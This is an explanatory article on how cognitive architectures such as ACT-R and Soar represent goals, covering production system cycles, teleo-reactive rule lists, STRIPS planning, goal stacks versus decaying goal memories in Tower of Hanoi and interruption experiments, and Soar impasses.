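# Goals and Condition-Action Rules in Cognitive Architectures

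## Production rules, working memory and goals

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a mind or an artificial agent. It consists of the memories, processes and learning mechanisms that stay the same from one task to the next, while the knowledge in the memories changes. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare it to the architecture of a building, which includes the foundation, roof and rooms but not the furniture. Two prominent examples are ACT-R, which psychologists use mainly to model human performance, and Soar, whose developers aim mainly to build general-purpose artificial agents.

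Some cognitive architectures store know-how as production rules, also called condition-action rules. Each rule pairs a pattern with an action to take when the pattern matches the current situation. Schunn and Klahr, in *Stances*, give the example of a person who hears the word "Fire!" and looks for the source of the shout. The rule specifies when to look but not the purpose of looking. Researchers disagree about where an agent made of such rules stores its goals, and whether it needs to store them at all.

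### The production system cycle

A set of production rules does nothing until some mechanism applies them. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe a production system as three components: the rules, a data base and an interpreter. The data base is a collection of symbols that reflects the state of the world. In psychological models it represents human short-term memory and typically has room for about seven items. Later writers mostly call it working memory. The interpreter runs one loop:

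1. It compares the conditions of the rules with the contents of working memory.
2. If several rules match, it chooses among them.
3. It carries out the action of the chosen rule, which may change working memory or send a command to a motor.
4. It starts again with working memory as the action left it.

An earlier version of the same survey, Davis and King (1975), in *An Overview of Production Systems*, traces two cycles of a very small system. Working memory has five places and starts with the items QQ, (EE FF), RR, XX, SS. New items enter at the front and push old ones off the far end, and any item that a rule matches moves to the front. There are two rules, which the interpreter tries in order:

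- If memory contains DD and an expression beginning with EE, put BB at the front.
- If memory contains XX, put CC at the front, then DD.

On the first cycle, the BB rule does not match because memory contains no DD. The XX rule matches, so XX moves to the front and CC and DD go in ahead of it. RR and SS drop out, leaving memory as DD, CC, XX, QQ, (EE FF). On the second cycle, the BB rule matches, and memory becomes BB, DD, (EE FF), CC, XX. The XX rule would have matched on that cycle too, but it is lower in the list.

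Neither rule mentions the other. The XX rule set off the BB rule only by leaving a DD where the interpreter would find it, and rules in a pure production system always interact this way. LibreTexts' *A Classical Architecture for Cognition* likens this to insects building a nest, where each addition changes what the next insect does. Unlike an ordinary computer program, a pure production system keeps no separate record of which step it has reached, so everything that varies while it runs has to go into working memory, including any goal it takes up or drops.

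The interpreter also checks all of working memory on every cycle, which takes computing time but lets the system respond to any change within a single step. Because no rule calls another, a programmer can add or delete one without editing the rest. Schunn and Klahr caution that this modularity is only partial in practice, because many rules rely on others to leave things in memory in a particular form.

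Conflict resolution is the choice among matching rules, and Davis and King list five ways of doing it. The interpreter can follow a fixed order of rules, as in the trace above. It can rank the items in memory and take the rule that matches the highest-ranking one. It can take the most specific rule, or consult a network that records which rules have precedence over which. Or it can go by recency, taking the rule it used last or the rule that mentions the newest item. The choice can greatly affect how a model behaves. Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, built several models of how people search their short-term memory. Davis and King report that some of these models behaved very differently even though they differed only in the order of two rules.

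Schunn and Klahr point out a weakness in fixed criteria, which is that the best ordering often changes from task to task and neither recency nor specificity predicts the change well. Later systems therefore keep a score for each rule, based on how often it has fired or led to success. Others let every matching rule fire at once. Soar does this with rules that propose and compare actions, and then selects one of the proposed actions. Schunn and Klahr say such schemes postpone the decision, since an agent with one body must still do one thing before another.

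The loop can also run in the opposite direction. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, starts from something it has to establish, such as the identity of an organism, and retrieves the rules whose actions would yield a conclusion about it. If the condition of one of those rules depends on an unknown fact, finding that fact becomes a new subgoal. The rules are still pairs of conditions and conclusions, but the interpreter uses them to work toward a goal. Davis and King similarly observe that a single set of grammar rules generates sentences when the interpreter matches the left-hand sides and recognises sentences when it matches the right-hand sides. To tell whether a system works toward goals, one therefore needs to know how the interpreter uses the rules as well as what the rules are.

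### From string rewriting to cognitive architectures

Production rules began as a tool of mathematical logic and had nothing to do with behaviour. In 1943 the logician Emil Post proposed treating any logical system as a set of rules by which one string of symbols produces another. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, give the general form of a rewriting rule as

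XYZ → XWZ

which means that wherever XYZ occurs, one may replace it with XWZ. The idea had forerunners. According to *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024), Axel Thue studied such one-way equations early in the twentieth century, and Post himself was using them in the 1920s. In the 1940s Post proved that string rewriting can compute whatever a Turing machine can.

Rules of this kind define which strings one can reach from a given start, but don't specify which string to reach. A procedure also needs a way to control which rule applies when, and Andrei Markov added one in the 1950s by ranking the rules by priority. Sumers and colleagues show how three prioritised rules divide a number by five. Given eleven strokes, the system replaces five strokes with a single mark, does so again, and halts with a quotient of two and a remainder of one.

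Newell brought production systems into psychology and artificial intelligence. From 1955 he had used computer simulation to study human thought, and the first results included the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) recounts. He then spent decades trying to overcome the inflexibility of those programs. Production systems offered a notation for human problem solving, and in this setting a condition could test an agent's goals as well as the state of the world. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972) Newell and Herbert Simon illustrated the format with a thermostat of four rules:

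- If the temperature is above 70 degrees and below 72, stop.
- If it is below 32, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
- If it is below 70 and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If it is above 72 and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

Newell and Simon recommended production systems as a notation, but they also had a "strong premonition" that human thinking is organised this way, though they conceded that they could not yet prove it. Davis and King considered the question open. John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, was much firmer in 1993, when he wrote that "cognitive skills are realized by production rules". Engineers meanwhile took up production systems because expert knowledge in medicine or chemistry often comes in separate pieces, which a programmer can add to a program one rule at a time.

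According to Sumers and colleagues, researchers turned production systems into cognitive architectures by adding sensors and motors, long-term memories, and a procedure for deciding what to do. They also kept these parts fixed. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, states that learning cannot alter the modules of either system or the connections between them. Learning alters the contents, which can grow very large. For example, a Soar program that flies a simulated fighter aircraft contains tens of thousands of rules. A particular goal, such as reaching the exit, is therefore part of the contents. The architecture determines only whether there is a place to store it and how other processes use it.

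### Goals, facts and know-how

A goal can be explicit or implicit. An explicit goal is a stored structure that represents a state to be brought about, and that other processes can read, compare and change. An implicit goal is an end that a system's behaviour serves although no structure in the system represents it. The four thermostat rules serve an implicit goal. They keep a room between 70 and 72 degrees, and those numbers appear in the rules' conditions, but no structure represents the desired temperature as something to achieve.

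Declarative knowledge consists of facts that an agent can retrieve and use in many ways. Procedural knowledge consists of ways of acting and takes effect when its conditions are met. Knowing that someone has shouted "Fire!" is declarative, while knowing how to leave a room is procedural. An explicit goal in working memory is declarative, and the rules that test for it are procedural. In Schunn and Klahr's example, when the goal is to leave the room, a rule adds the subgoal of finding the exit.

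A symbol can steer the rules without being a goal. Programmers sometimes have one rule put an arbitrary token in working memory solely to trigger one other rule on the next cycle. Davis and King give the example of a token named A00124 and consider the practice a sign that the problem does not suit a production system. They contrast such tokens with symbols that mark a recognisable state and so activate a whole class of rules. A00124 influences what happens next, but it represents no state that the system could reach or fail to reach, and renaming it "goal-reach-exit" would not change that.

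### A robot that must reach its charger

Suppose a small robot has to get to a charging point when its battery runs low. An engineer can build this behavior in at least three ways, which might all look the same to an onlooker.

The simplest robot reacts to what it senses. A lamp marks the charger, and when the battery is low the robot follows three rules, taking the first whose condition holds:

1. If the charging contacts are touching, do nothing.
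2. If the lamp is straight ahead, move forward.
3. Otherwise, rotate.

Machines of roughly this kind existed by the early 1950s. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises", and Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes their works as a phototube and two vacuum-tube amplifiers driving relays for the steering and drive motors. A tortoise would move around near a lighted hutch until its battery ran low, then enter the hutch to recharge.

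The rule list follows a pattern that Nils Nilsson introduced in 1994 as teleo-reactive programs. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) explains that they are called *teleo* because the rules direct an agent toward a goal, and *reactive* because the agent keeps monitoring its surroundings. They differ from the textbook production system in that an action such as moving forward continues as long as its condition remains the first true one in the list, instead of taking place once per cycle.

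Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, also shows why such a list succeeds. The programmer works backward from the goal. From the top down, the conditions are K₁ to Kₘ and the actions are a₁ to aₘ. K₁ is the goal condition, and a₁ is to do nothing. For each lower rule, if Kᵢ is the first true condition, continuing aᵢ must normally bring about some condition Kⱼ higher in the list (j < i). The list must also be complete, so that at least one condition holds in every situation. Given both properties, the robot always reaches K₁, barring errors of sensing or execution, because some rule always applies, its action leads to a rule further up, and the list is finite. In the charger example, rotating brings the lamp into line, and moving forward brings the contacts together.

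Nilsson makes that argument, but nothing in the robot represents it. Rule 2 pairs the sight of the lamp with forward motion, without stating that moving forward will bring the robot to the charger or have any other effect. The designer used information about outcomes only to choose and order the rules. Its absence from the robot matters when circumstances change. If someone sets up a second lamp across the room, the robot may well drive to that one. Something similar happened with Walter's machines. According to IEEE Spectrum, two of them, each carrying a light, would lock on to each other and approach, then veer away at close range.

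A second robot keeps its destination in working memory. Nilsson's program *goto(loc)* supplies the rules, with *loc* standing for a pair of map coordinates:

1. If the robot's position equals *loc*, do nothing.
2. If its heading equals the course from its position to *loc*, move forward.
3. Otherwise, rotate.

A final rule sets *loc* to the coordinates of the charger if the battery is low. The robot now has an explicit goal, though a modest one. Nilsson allows a user, a higher-level program or a circuit to set *loc*, and to reset it while the robot is moving. The same three rules will take the robot to a doorway or a workbench, whereas the lamp-following robot would need new rules or a relocated lamp. The system can also detect that it has arrived by comparing *loc* with its current position.

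Rule 2 still doesn't represent outcomes. The goal specifies where the robot should end up, and the rule pairs a heading with an action, but no structure connects the two by recording that moving forward on this heading reduces the distance to *loc*. If a heavy box is in the way, the robot will keep driving into it. Nilsson handles obstacles with another program, *amble(loc)*, which tests whether the direct path is clear and, if it isn't, first heads for a point to the side of the obstacle. This works and shows that rules can cope with a good deal, although Nilsson again had to work out for himself that going round an obstacle helps.

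The third robot plans. Its design goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver for robots that Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described some two decades before Nilsson's rule lists. The system stores a world model, which is a set of statements taken to be true, and a goal, which is a statement to be made true. It also stores a description of each operator, or unit of action. The description gives the operator's name, its preconditions and its effects, and the effects consist of a list of statements to delete from the model and a list to add. Suppose that the robot is in the hall, the charger stands in an alcove, and a box blocks the alcove's doorway. Three operators will do:

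| Operator | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to doorway | Robot in hall | Robot in hall | Robot at doorway |
| Push box aside | Robot at doorway; box in doorway | Box in doorway | Doorway clear |
| Enter alcove | Robot at doorway; doorway clear | Robot at doorway | Robot at charger |

The goal is "robot at charger". STRIPS first checks the model and finds that the goal does not yet hold. It then looks for an operator whose effects would remove the difference, a strategy taken from the General Problem Solver. "Enter alcove" adds the missing statement, but neither of its preconditions holds, so they become subgoals. "Push box aside" would clear the doorway, and "go to doorway" would put the robot in place. Only "go to doorway" can apply at the start. Applying it yields a new model in which the robot is at the doorway. Pushing the box aside then yields a model in which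 the doorway is clear, and entering the alcove yields one in which the goal holds. The plan is those three steps in that order, and STRIPS finds it without a rule written for boxes in doorways.

All of this happens before the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator, which the program applies to a model while planning, from the routine that turns the wheels. They also keep the descriptions short by assuming that anything an operator's lists leave out stays the same. Cordell Green's earlier theorem-proving system needed extra axioms to establish, for instance, that a box stays in place when the robot drives somewhere else.

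Planning can require a large search when many operators apply, and the plan's quality depends on the accuracy of the model. If a passer-by pushes the box back after the robot has set off, the plan contains no step for that, while a rule list that continuously tests for obstacles would respond at once. Nilsson said he developed his reactive programs to deal with this sort of difficulty, where surroundings change and actions misfire.

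The example distinguishes production rules, operators and goals. A production rule links a situation to an action but does not specify the outcome. An operator, in the planner's sense, links a situation and an action to an outcome, but being able to apply it is not a reason to do so. A goal specifies an outcome but no action. PRODIGY, an architecture developed from the mid-1980s, has two kinds of rule for this reason. According to Langley and colleagues, its domain rules encode the effects that actions have under given conditions, and its control rules determine which operator or goal to select or reject. Soar uses "operator" more loosely, for an action that some rules propose, others evaluate and others carry out. A Soar operator need not include a description of its effects.

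Textbook classifications tend to omit the middle case. Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) distinguish simple reflex agents, which run on condition-action rules and have no memory, from agents with goals, which have a description of desirable situations and consider future events. The robot with the stored coordinates has such a description but does not consider future events. A designer can give an agent a goal without giving it the ability to work out how to reach that goal.

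### Four answers

Researchers differ on where the goals of a rule-based system are. One view is that goals are data stored in working memory, which rules consult like any other item there. Another is that practice turns goals into rules, because the learning mechanisms that Laird describes in ACT-R and Soar compile a stretch of reasoning into a single new rule that skips the intermediate steps. Some researchers hold that rules suffice without stored goals if a designer or a learning process has arranged them so that each action tends to make the next one possible. Others place the goal in an observer's description of the behaviour, much as Walter wrote of the "desire" of two machines built from phototubes and relays.

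## Goals as stored data that rules consult

A program that works by comparing its current situation with a desired one needs a record of the desired one. This is the oldest argument for treating goals as data, and the General Problem Solver applied it in the late 1950s. Newell and Simon described a problem as a set of states, with operators that lead from one state to another. Anderson (1993) explains that in a maze, the states might be locations, and a solution is a route from the starting location to one that satisfies the goal.

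The program looked for such a route by means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Pick an operator that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the operator can apply, apply it and go back to step 1.
4. If it can't, set up the subgoal of reaching a state in which it can. Pursue the subgoal by the same steps, then return to the goal that gave rise to it.

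The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows what this procedure has to store. Four disks, numbered 1 to 4 from smallest to largest, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to rebuild the tower on peg C. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. Disk 4 has to move to C, but the other three are on top of it. Disk 3 therefore has to go to B, which requires disk 2 to go to C, which requires disk 1 to go to B. The solver can move disk 1 and then disk 2. Disk 1 now blocks disk 3 from moving to B, so the solver needs another subgoal, moving disk 1 to C.

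At that point the next move depends on the destination as well as the positions of the disks. If the goal were to build the tower on B, the same position would require moving disk 1 to A instead, so a rule that tested only the positions could not be right in both cases. A programmer could write separate rules for towers on B and C, but a single set that reads the destination from memory covers both, as well as the intermediate destinations.

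### A rule that tests for a goal

ACT-R keeps the current goal in a buffer, one of a few small stores that connect its rules to modules such as vision and declarative memory. The rules can match only against the contents of these buffers and cannot search the whole of memory. *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, by Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, illustrates this with a model of people running a simulated sugar factory. Each day the participant picks a workforce between 1 and 9, then learns the day's output, which can range from 1 to 12 tons. The aim is to hold output at 9 tons. Participants are not told that output equals twice the workforce minus the previous day's output, give or take a random ton.

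The model stores each day as a chunk, ACT-R's unit of declarative memory. The chunk records the previous output, the number of workers and the new output. The goal is a chunk of the same kind with a gap in it, for example: previous output 7, workers unknown, output 9. Two rules fill the gap:

- If the goal is to find the workforce for output G, and the last output was O, then request from declarative memory a day that went from O to G.
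- If the goal is to find the workforce, and memory has returned a day with W workers, then set the workforce to W.

If memory contains no day that went from 7 to 9, ACT-R might return a near match, at a penalty, such as a day that went from 6 to 9 with 8 workers. The model then picks 8 workers. People hit the target on 8 of the first 40 days and 15 of the next 40, compared with 9 and 14 for the model.

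Neither rule contains the number 9, so if the target changes to 4 tons, only the goal chunk has to change. The goal also makes related facts easier to retrieve, because its contents spread activation to their chunks. When the model completes a goal, ACT-R adds the chunk to declarative memory, where it can serve as a record of another past day. Goals and facts thus have the same format in ACT-R, and they differ in where they are held and how the rules use them.

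### What the goal is worth

Several rules often match the same goal. ACT-R then compares their utilities, and in version 5.0, which Taatgen and colleagues describe, the value of the goal was part of the calculation:

U = PG − C

P is the estimated probability of achieving the goal if the rule fires, G is the value of the goal, and C is the estimated cost of achieving it. ACT-R measures cost in time, so G is the amount of time the goal is worth.

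ACT-R learns P and C from experience. C is the total time spent divided by the number of attempts. P is the share of attempts that succeeded, except that each rule starts with some imaginary attempts, so that one early failure does not bring its estimate down to zero. If the starting estimate is θ and its strength is V, then after *a* successes and *b* failures

P = (θV + a) / (V + a + b)

If a rule's P starts at 0.5 with a strength of 10, and the rule then succeeds in nine of its next ten uses, P becomes (5 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 0.7.

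In one experiment that ACT-R researchers have modelled this way, people build a stick of a given length from shorter and longer ones. To make a length of 125 from sticks of 15, 55 and 250, they can add short sticks (55 + 55 + 15) or subtract from the long one (250 − 55 − 55 − 15). Suppose that subtracting works nine times in ten and takes five seconds, while adding works six times in ten and takes two. If the goal is worth 20 seconds, subtracting has a utility of 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 and adding has 0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10. If the goal is worth only 5 seconds, the utilities are −0.5 and 1, so adding is better. Because of random noise, the model doesn't always pick the rule with the higher utility. The chance of picking a rule with utility *U* is proportional to e^(*U*/*t*), where *t* is usually about 0.5, so the model would subtract 99.8 percent of the time at the higher goal value and add 95 percent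 of the time at the lower one.

The value of the goal, G, can therefore reverse a choice between two rules that both match. But G is only a number and does not identify the current goal. Later versions of ACT-R dropped G. They adjust a rule's utility, U, after each reward by adding α(R − U), where α is a learning rate and R is the reward minus the time between the rule's firing and the reward. The modeller decides which events bring a reward, and achieving the goal may be one of them. Under this scheme, only the test in a rule's condition ties the rule to a particular goal.

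### The goal stack

Means-ends analysis needs more than one goal at a time, since the plans for disks 2, 3 and 4 have to wait while disk 1 moves. Earlier versions of ACT-R kept the waiting goals on a stack, a list that a program can add to or remove from only at the top. A new subgoal goes on top and controls behaviour until the model achieves it. The subgoal then comes off, and the goal beneath takes over. In the puzzle above, the stack has "disk 4 to C" at the bottom, then "disk 3 to B", then "disk 2 to C". Once disk 2 has moved, the top goal is "disk 3 to B", which the solver needs next.

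People's pauses are consistent with this account. Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere timed participants on the Tower of Hanoi and found that the data confirmed ACT-R's predictions about how people manage goals. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) reprints the average times for four-disk problems that participants solved without a wasted move. The first move took 9.7 seconds, the ninth 6.6 and the thirteenth 5.4, while every other move took between 2.0 and 3.1. At each of the three slow moves, the solver has to plan for the largest disk still out of place, and the plan involves four disks at the first move, three at the ninth and two at the thirteenth.

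However, the instructions told participants to get the larger disks into place first and then concentrate on the smaller ones. Anderson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the apparent subgoals reflect only the logical structure of the puzzle. The timing data are good evidence that people can work from a hierarchy of goals when instructed to, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

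The stack also assumes perfect memory. The solver forms the goal "disk 3 to B" before the first move and needs it again after the second, five to ten seconds later, with much distracting thought in between. People usually lose track of some facts over such an interval and confuse the order of others, but the stack keeps every goal intact and in order. Anderson and Lebiere, who built the stack into ACT-R, admitted in 1998 to "not being particularly sanguine about this feature".

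Altmann and Trafton trace the assumption that earlier goals remain available to early research on problem solving. Making that assumption let researchers study the sequence of steps people take without a theory of memory. Some psychologists later treated the assumption as a finding. In 1993 Goschke and Kuhl reported that people remember a list of actions better if they intend to perform them than if they expect to watch someone else do so. They related this result to an earlier version of ACT, in which goals keep their activation without rehearsal. Altmann and Trafton point out that Goschke and Kuhl's participants had two seconds to rehearse the actions before the test, which might explain the advantage without any special store.

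Other evidence goes against the stack more directly. In tasks that don't force a last-in, first-out order, people take up their goals in highly idiosyncratic orders. They also systematically forget certain goals, such as taking the original out of a photocopier after collecting the copies. The main goal is complete by then, and a stack doesn't easily explain why people miss the remaining step.

### Goals that fade

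Altmann and Trafton switched off ACT-R's goal stack and stored goals in its ordinary declarative memory. Every chunk in that memory has an activation, a number that rises with use and falls with time. When the solver tries to recall what it is doing, it retrieves the most active goal. Goals it has already achieved lose activation only gradually, so they continue to compete with the current one.

Altmann and Trafton call the strength of this competition the interference level, which is the expected activation of the most active rival. A new goal's activation has to exceed this level before the goal can direct behaviour reliably. The solver raises the goal's activation by strengthening, which means retrieving the goal repeatedly for a second or so. If the solver set a goal aside some time ago, newer goals are now more active, so retrieving the old goal takes priming, a boost in activation from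 an associated cue. The association forms only if the solver attended to the cue and the goal together before setting the goal aside.

The formula for activation is a simplified version of ACT-R's general one:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here *m* is the activation of the goal, *n* is the number of times the solver has retrieved it, and *T* is its age. The model allows one retrieval every 100 milliseconds. With *T* in 100-millisecond cycles, a goal retrieved once in its first cycle has an activation of ln 1 = 0, which is also the threshold below which retrieval fails.

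Suppose the solver strengthens a goal for 1.5 seconds, retrieving it 15 times in 15 cycles. The goal's activation reaches ln(15/√15) = ln 3.87 = 1.35. The solver then turns to other work. When the goal is seven seconds old, *T* is 70 and the activation has fallen to ln(15/√70) = ln 1.79 = 0.58.

Seven seconds is Altmann and Trafton's estimate of how often a new goal arose in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. Participants took about 150 seconds over one four-disk and one five-disk problem, which together call for 23 goals. If the solver strengthened every earlier goal equally, and a new one arose every *t* cycles, the interference level is approximately

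ln n − ½ ln t − s ln(1/(2s) − 1)

where *s* sets the amount of noise. With *t* = 70 and their setting of *s* = 0.3, this comes to ln n − 2.00. The two formulas give the following values for three amounts of strengthening:

| Strengthening | Retrievals | Peak activation | Interference level | Lead over rivals | Age at which the goal reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 | 0.80 | −0.39 | 1.20 | 2.5 s |
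| 1.5 s | 15 | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 22.5 s |
| 3.0 s | 30 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 90 s |

Half a second per goal is too short, because the solver loses the goal more than four seconds before the next one arises. Three seconds makes the goal last but shrinks its lead over older goals, because their activation grows faster with the number of retrievals, *n*. A new goal at its peak has had *n* retrievals in *n* cycles, so its activation is ln(n/√n), or half of ln n. The older goals had the same number of retrievals, but their ages depend on the pace of the task, so their activation rises by the full ln n. Altmann and Trafton conclude that one to two seconds per goal is about right. Participants spent 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that require planning, in both sizes of puzzle, which leaves some time for working out the next goal.

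The simulation relies on the disks for priming. The solver has to attend to a disk while deciding where it should go, which forms an association between the disk and its destination. Later, each move usually uncovers the disk that the solver should consider next, and seeing it primes the goal's retrieval. This is plausible, but Altmann and Trafton acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that participants use disks as cues.

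Altmann and Trafton first adjusted their simulation to fit the times between moves, where it accounted for 99 percent of the variance in four-disk problems and 95 percent in five-disk problems. A simulation with a stack fits those times equally well, so the times don't distinguish the two. Mistakes distinguish them better, because a perfect stack never returns the wrong goal, and the simulation that used one solved every problem in the fewest possible moves. Altmann and Trafton's simulation sometimes retrieves an old goal by chance and makes a wrong move. Without further adjustment, it predicted an average of 17.7 moves for four-disk problems, whose shortest solution is 15, and 50.6 for five-disk problems, whose shortest solution is 31. Participants averaged 19.2 and 53.5.

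Altmann and Trafton tested whether people store subgoals at all or instead look at the disks after each move and work out the plan again. They disabled the retrieval of old goals in their simulation, so that it had to replan from the largest misplaced disk whenever its simpler heuristics gave no answer. On four-disk problems, the predicted times remained close to people's actual times, except at the fifth move. On five-disk problems, the simulation was much too slow at several moves and accounted for only 52 percent of the variance. The evidence for stored subgoals therefore comes largely from the five-disk problems. Even the disabled simulation starts from a goal, the final position of the largest disk, but it can read that off the display.

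### Interrupting people in mid-plan

If a goal is an ordinary memory, it should take longer to retrieve after going unused for a while. John Anderson and Scott Douglass tested this in 2001 with 15-move Tower of Hanoi problems. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (2006), report that participants slowed down at the moves where they had to retrieve a goal. The older the goal, the more they slowed down and the more likely they were to forget it. Anderson and Douglass reproduced these results with an ACT-R model in which goals decay like other memories.

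However, their model kept one feature of the stack, a pointer from each subgoal to its parent goal. The model can therefore fail to retrieve a goal but never retrieves the wrong one, whereas in Altmann and Trafton's model a wrong goal can intrude. Anderson and Douglass also differed from Altmann and Trafton in holding that people don't rehearse a goal before setting it aside, so the difficulty comes when they return to it.

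Hodgetts and Jones tried to distinguish between these accounts by interrupting people during the Tower of London, a related puzzle in which participants rearrange five equal-sized coloured disks on three pegs to match a picture. Twenty students planned for at least eight seconds, then began a six-move solution. On some trials the program stopped them after the third move and gave them a short mood checklist. Without an interruption, the fourth move took 2.65 seconds. It took about 4.9 seconds after a 6-second interruption and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one.

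Decay predicts this difference, but a perfect stack does not, because the next goal is always at the top. The results gave less support to rehearsal. On half of the interrupted trials, a button showed how long the interruption would last, and participants could wait as long as they liked before pressing it. They spent no more time preparing for a long interruption than for a short one, contrary to an early version of Altmann and Trafton's model.

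The kind of interruption also matters. In a later experiment, Hodgetts and Jones removed the target picture once participants had finished planning, so they could no longer reconstruct the plan by looking at it. All the interruptions lasted nine seconds. The next move took 1.99 seconds without an interruption, 2.84 after a blank screen, 5.17 after four easy sums and 6.80 after one hard sum.

Decay over time can't explain these differences, since the time was the same in every interrupted condition. Nor can the number of competing goals, because four easy sums involve more separate tasks than one hard sum. Lost rehearsal time might contribute, but people were slower even after a blank screen, when they could have rehearsed freely. As one possible explanation, which they did not test, Hodgetts and Jones suggest that a demanding task uses up a limited supply of the activation that spreads from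 whatever a person is attending to, leaving less for the suspended goal. In another experiment, the same sums had no reliable effect on planning time when they came between two puzzles, which suggests that the delay comes from holding on to an unfinished goal and not merely from switching tasks.

These experiments are consistent with the idea that goals are stored as data. If a goal existed only in the rules, there would be no obvious reason for an 18-second delay to hurt performance more than a 6-second one. But the results are evidence against a separate memory that holds only goals and never loses them.

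### ACT-R after the stack

The 1999 conference version of Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for Goals* proposed keeping the architecture's stack but limiting it to two elements. This would discourage modellers from storing a task's goals there while preserving the stack's uses in attention and learning. ACT-R's developers instead removed the stack. In his comparison of ACT-R and Soar, Laird describes working memory in the current version of ACT-R as a fixed set of buffers, each with room for one chunk. Agents that act in the outside world have a goal buffer and an imaginal buffer, which modellers use for intermediate results. Because space is so limited, models make extensive use of declarative memory for anything they put aside. This can include a suspended goal, which must then be retrieved before it can be resumed.

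PRIMs 2.0, a descendant of ACT-R, loosens the connection between rules and goals further. In *A Model of Distraction using new Architectural Mechanisms to Manage Multiple Goals*, Taatgen, Katidioti and colleagues object that a stack normally lets only one goal act at a time, while goals actually compete, as when someone makes a phone call while driving. Their system holds several goals in the goal buffer at once, each with its own activation. Solving an equation such as 5x + 2 = 12 involves four goals: reading the equation, transforming it, doing the arithmetic and giving the answer. The units that carry out the work don't test for these goals. A goal only spreads activation to the units associated with it, which makes the system more likely to choose them, though it can still choose something outside the task.

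They used the system to model people playing computer games while an irrelevant video ran on the other side of the screen. In a game that required mental arithmetic, players looked at the video more often as the sums became harder. In a game of spotting differences between pictures, they looked at it less often as the pictures became more crowded. The model explains the arithmetic result because the video can attract attention only when vision is free, and hard sums leave vision free more often. To explain the picture result, the model must also assume that the video attracts attention less strongly when many shapes on the screen are still unexamined. The close match in numbers also depended on fitting one parameter to the data, so the trend in the arithmetic game is the better evidence. A goal in this system is still stored data, but it influences behaviour without any rule checking for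 it.

### Impasses in Soar

Soar creates subgoals when its rules run out. Rules propose operators and state preferences among them, and a fixed decision procedure then tries to select one. If the preferences don't settle the matter, or the selected operator can't be carried through, Soar has reached an impasse. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, distinguishes three kinds:

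- **State no-change.** No rule proposes an operator. The agent usually has to come up with a new one for the situation.
- **Operator tie or conflict.** Rules propose several operators, and the preferences among them are insufficient or contradictory. A robot on its way to a distant room may have one operator for each adjacent room and no reason to prefer any of them.
- **Operator no-change.** The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next. Often it is too abstract for any rule to carry out directly, as "fetch" might be for a robot that tidies a room. It may also be a physical action that takes time, in which case the agent usually just waits.

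The Soar manual distinguishes ties from conflicts and adds constraint failures, which occur, for example, when rules mark two different operators as required.

In each case Soar creates a substate, a new structure in working memory that records the type of impasse and links to the state in which it arose. The agent then proposes, selects and applies operators inside the substate. To break the tie between rooms, the robot can use an internal model to simulate moving into each one and find which brings it closer to its destination. To carry out "fetch", it can propose smaller operators such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. If one of these leads to another impasse, Soar adds another substate below the first.

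The substate has its own store of preferences, so reasoning there doesn't disturb the decisions above it. That reasoning can use everything in the states above but has no direct access to the sensors and motors. When it produces a result that lets a higher state proceed, such as a preference for one room over the others, Soar deletes the substate and keeps only the result. Soar can also learn a new rule from that result.

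A change in the world can end a substate too. Suppose an agent is considering which of several blocks to add to a tower, and someone takes away all but one of them. The rules withdraw the proposals for the missing blocks, Soar selects the remaining proposal, and the substate disappears even though its reasoning was unfinished. Soar can check for such changes on every cycle because it keeps all the states active at once. A system with a simple goal stack works on the top goal and returns to the others only when that goal is removed.

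Means-ends analysis requires no separate program in Soar. *Soar* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) demonstrates this on the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame to reach a target arrangement. One rule gives the highest preference to any move that puts a tile into its target position. When an operator can't apply to the current state, a general default rule sets a subgoal of finding a state in which it can. Together, the two rules reproduce steps 2 and 4 of the General Problem Solver's method.

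Without the rule about target positions, the agent can still use subgoals to choose its moves. In one example, tiles 5, 6 and 7 can each slide into the empty space, and the agent has no preference among them. This tie creates a subgoal, in which the agent simulates each move. Moving tile 6 puts it in its target position and scores 1. The other moves each take a tile out of its target position and score −1. The agent therefore prefers to move tile 6, and the subgoal ends.

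### Where Soar's goals come from

The 1987 paper states that in Soar "goals are created only in response to impasses", while Laird's 2022 introduction states that "there is no predefined structure for goals or even operators". The first suggests that the architecture controls goals, and the second that it has no special provision for them.

Descriptions of Soar use the word "goal" for different things. In the 1987 version, each level of the hierarchy had a slot for a goal, and the architecture filled the lower slots when impasses arose. Rules could influence the choice of operators and states, but they couldn't select a goal. In the current version, the corresponding structure is the substate. Laird notes that Soar's developers have called it both "substate" and "subgoal", and he prefers "substate" because information about a subgoal is only part of what a state contains. His remark about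 predefined structure concerns the rest of working memory, where the programmer may choose how to represent the goal of the agent's task.

The 1987 principle accounts for the goals that an agent sets up while pursuing another goal, but not for the goal of the task itself, which someone has to provide. The trace of the eight puzzle begins with a top goal that no impasse produced. This goal is labelled with the name of the puzzle and has a description of the target arrangement.

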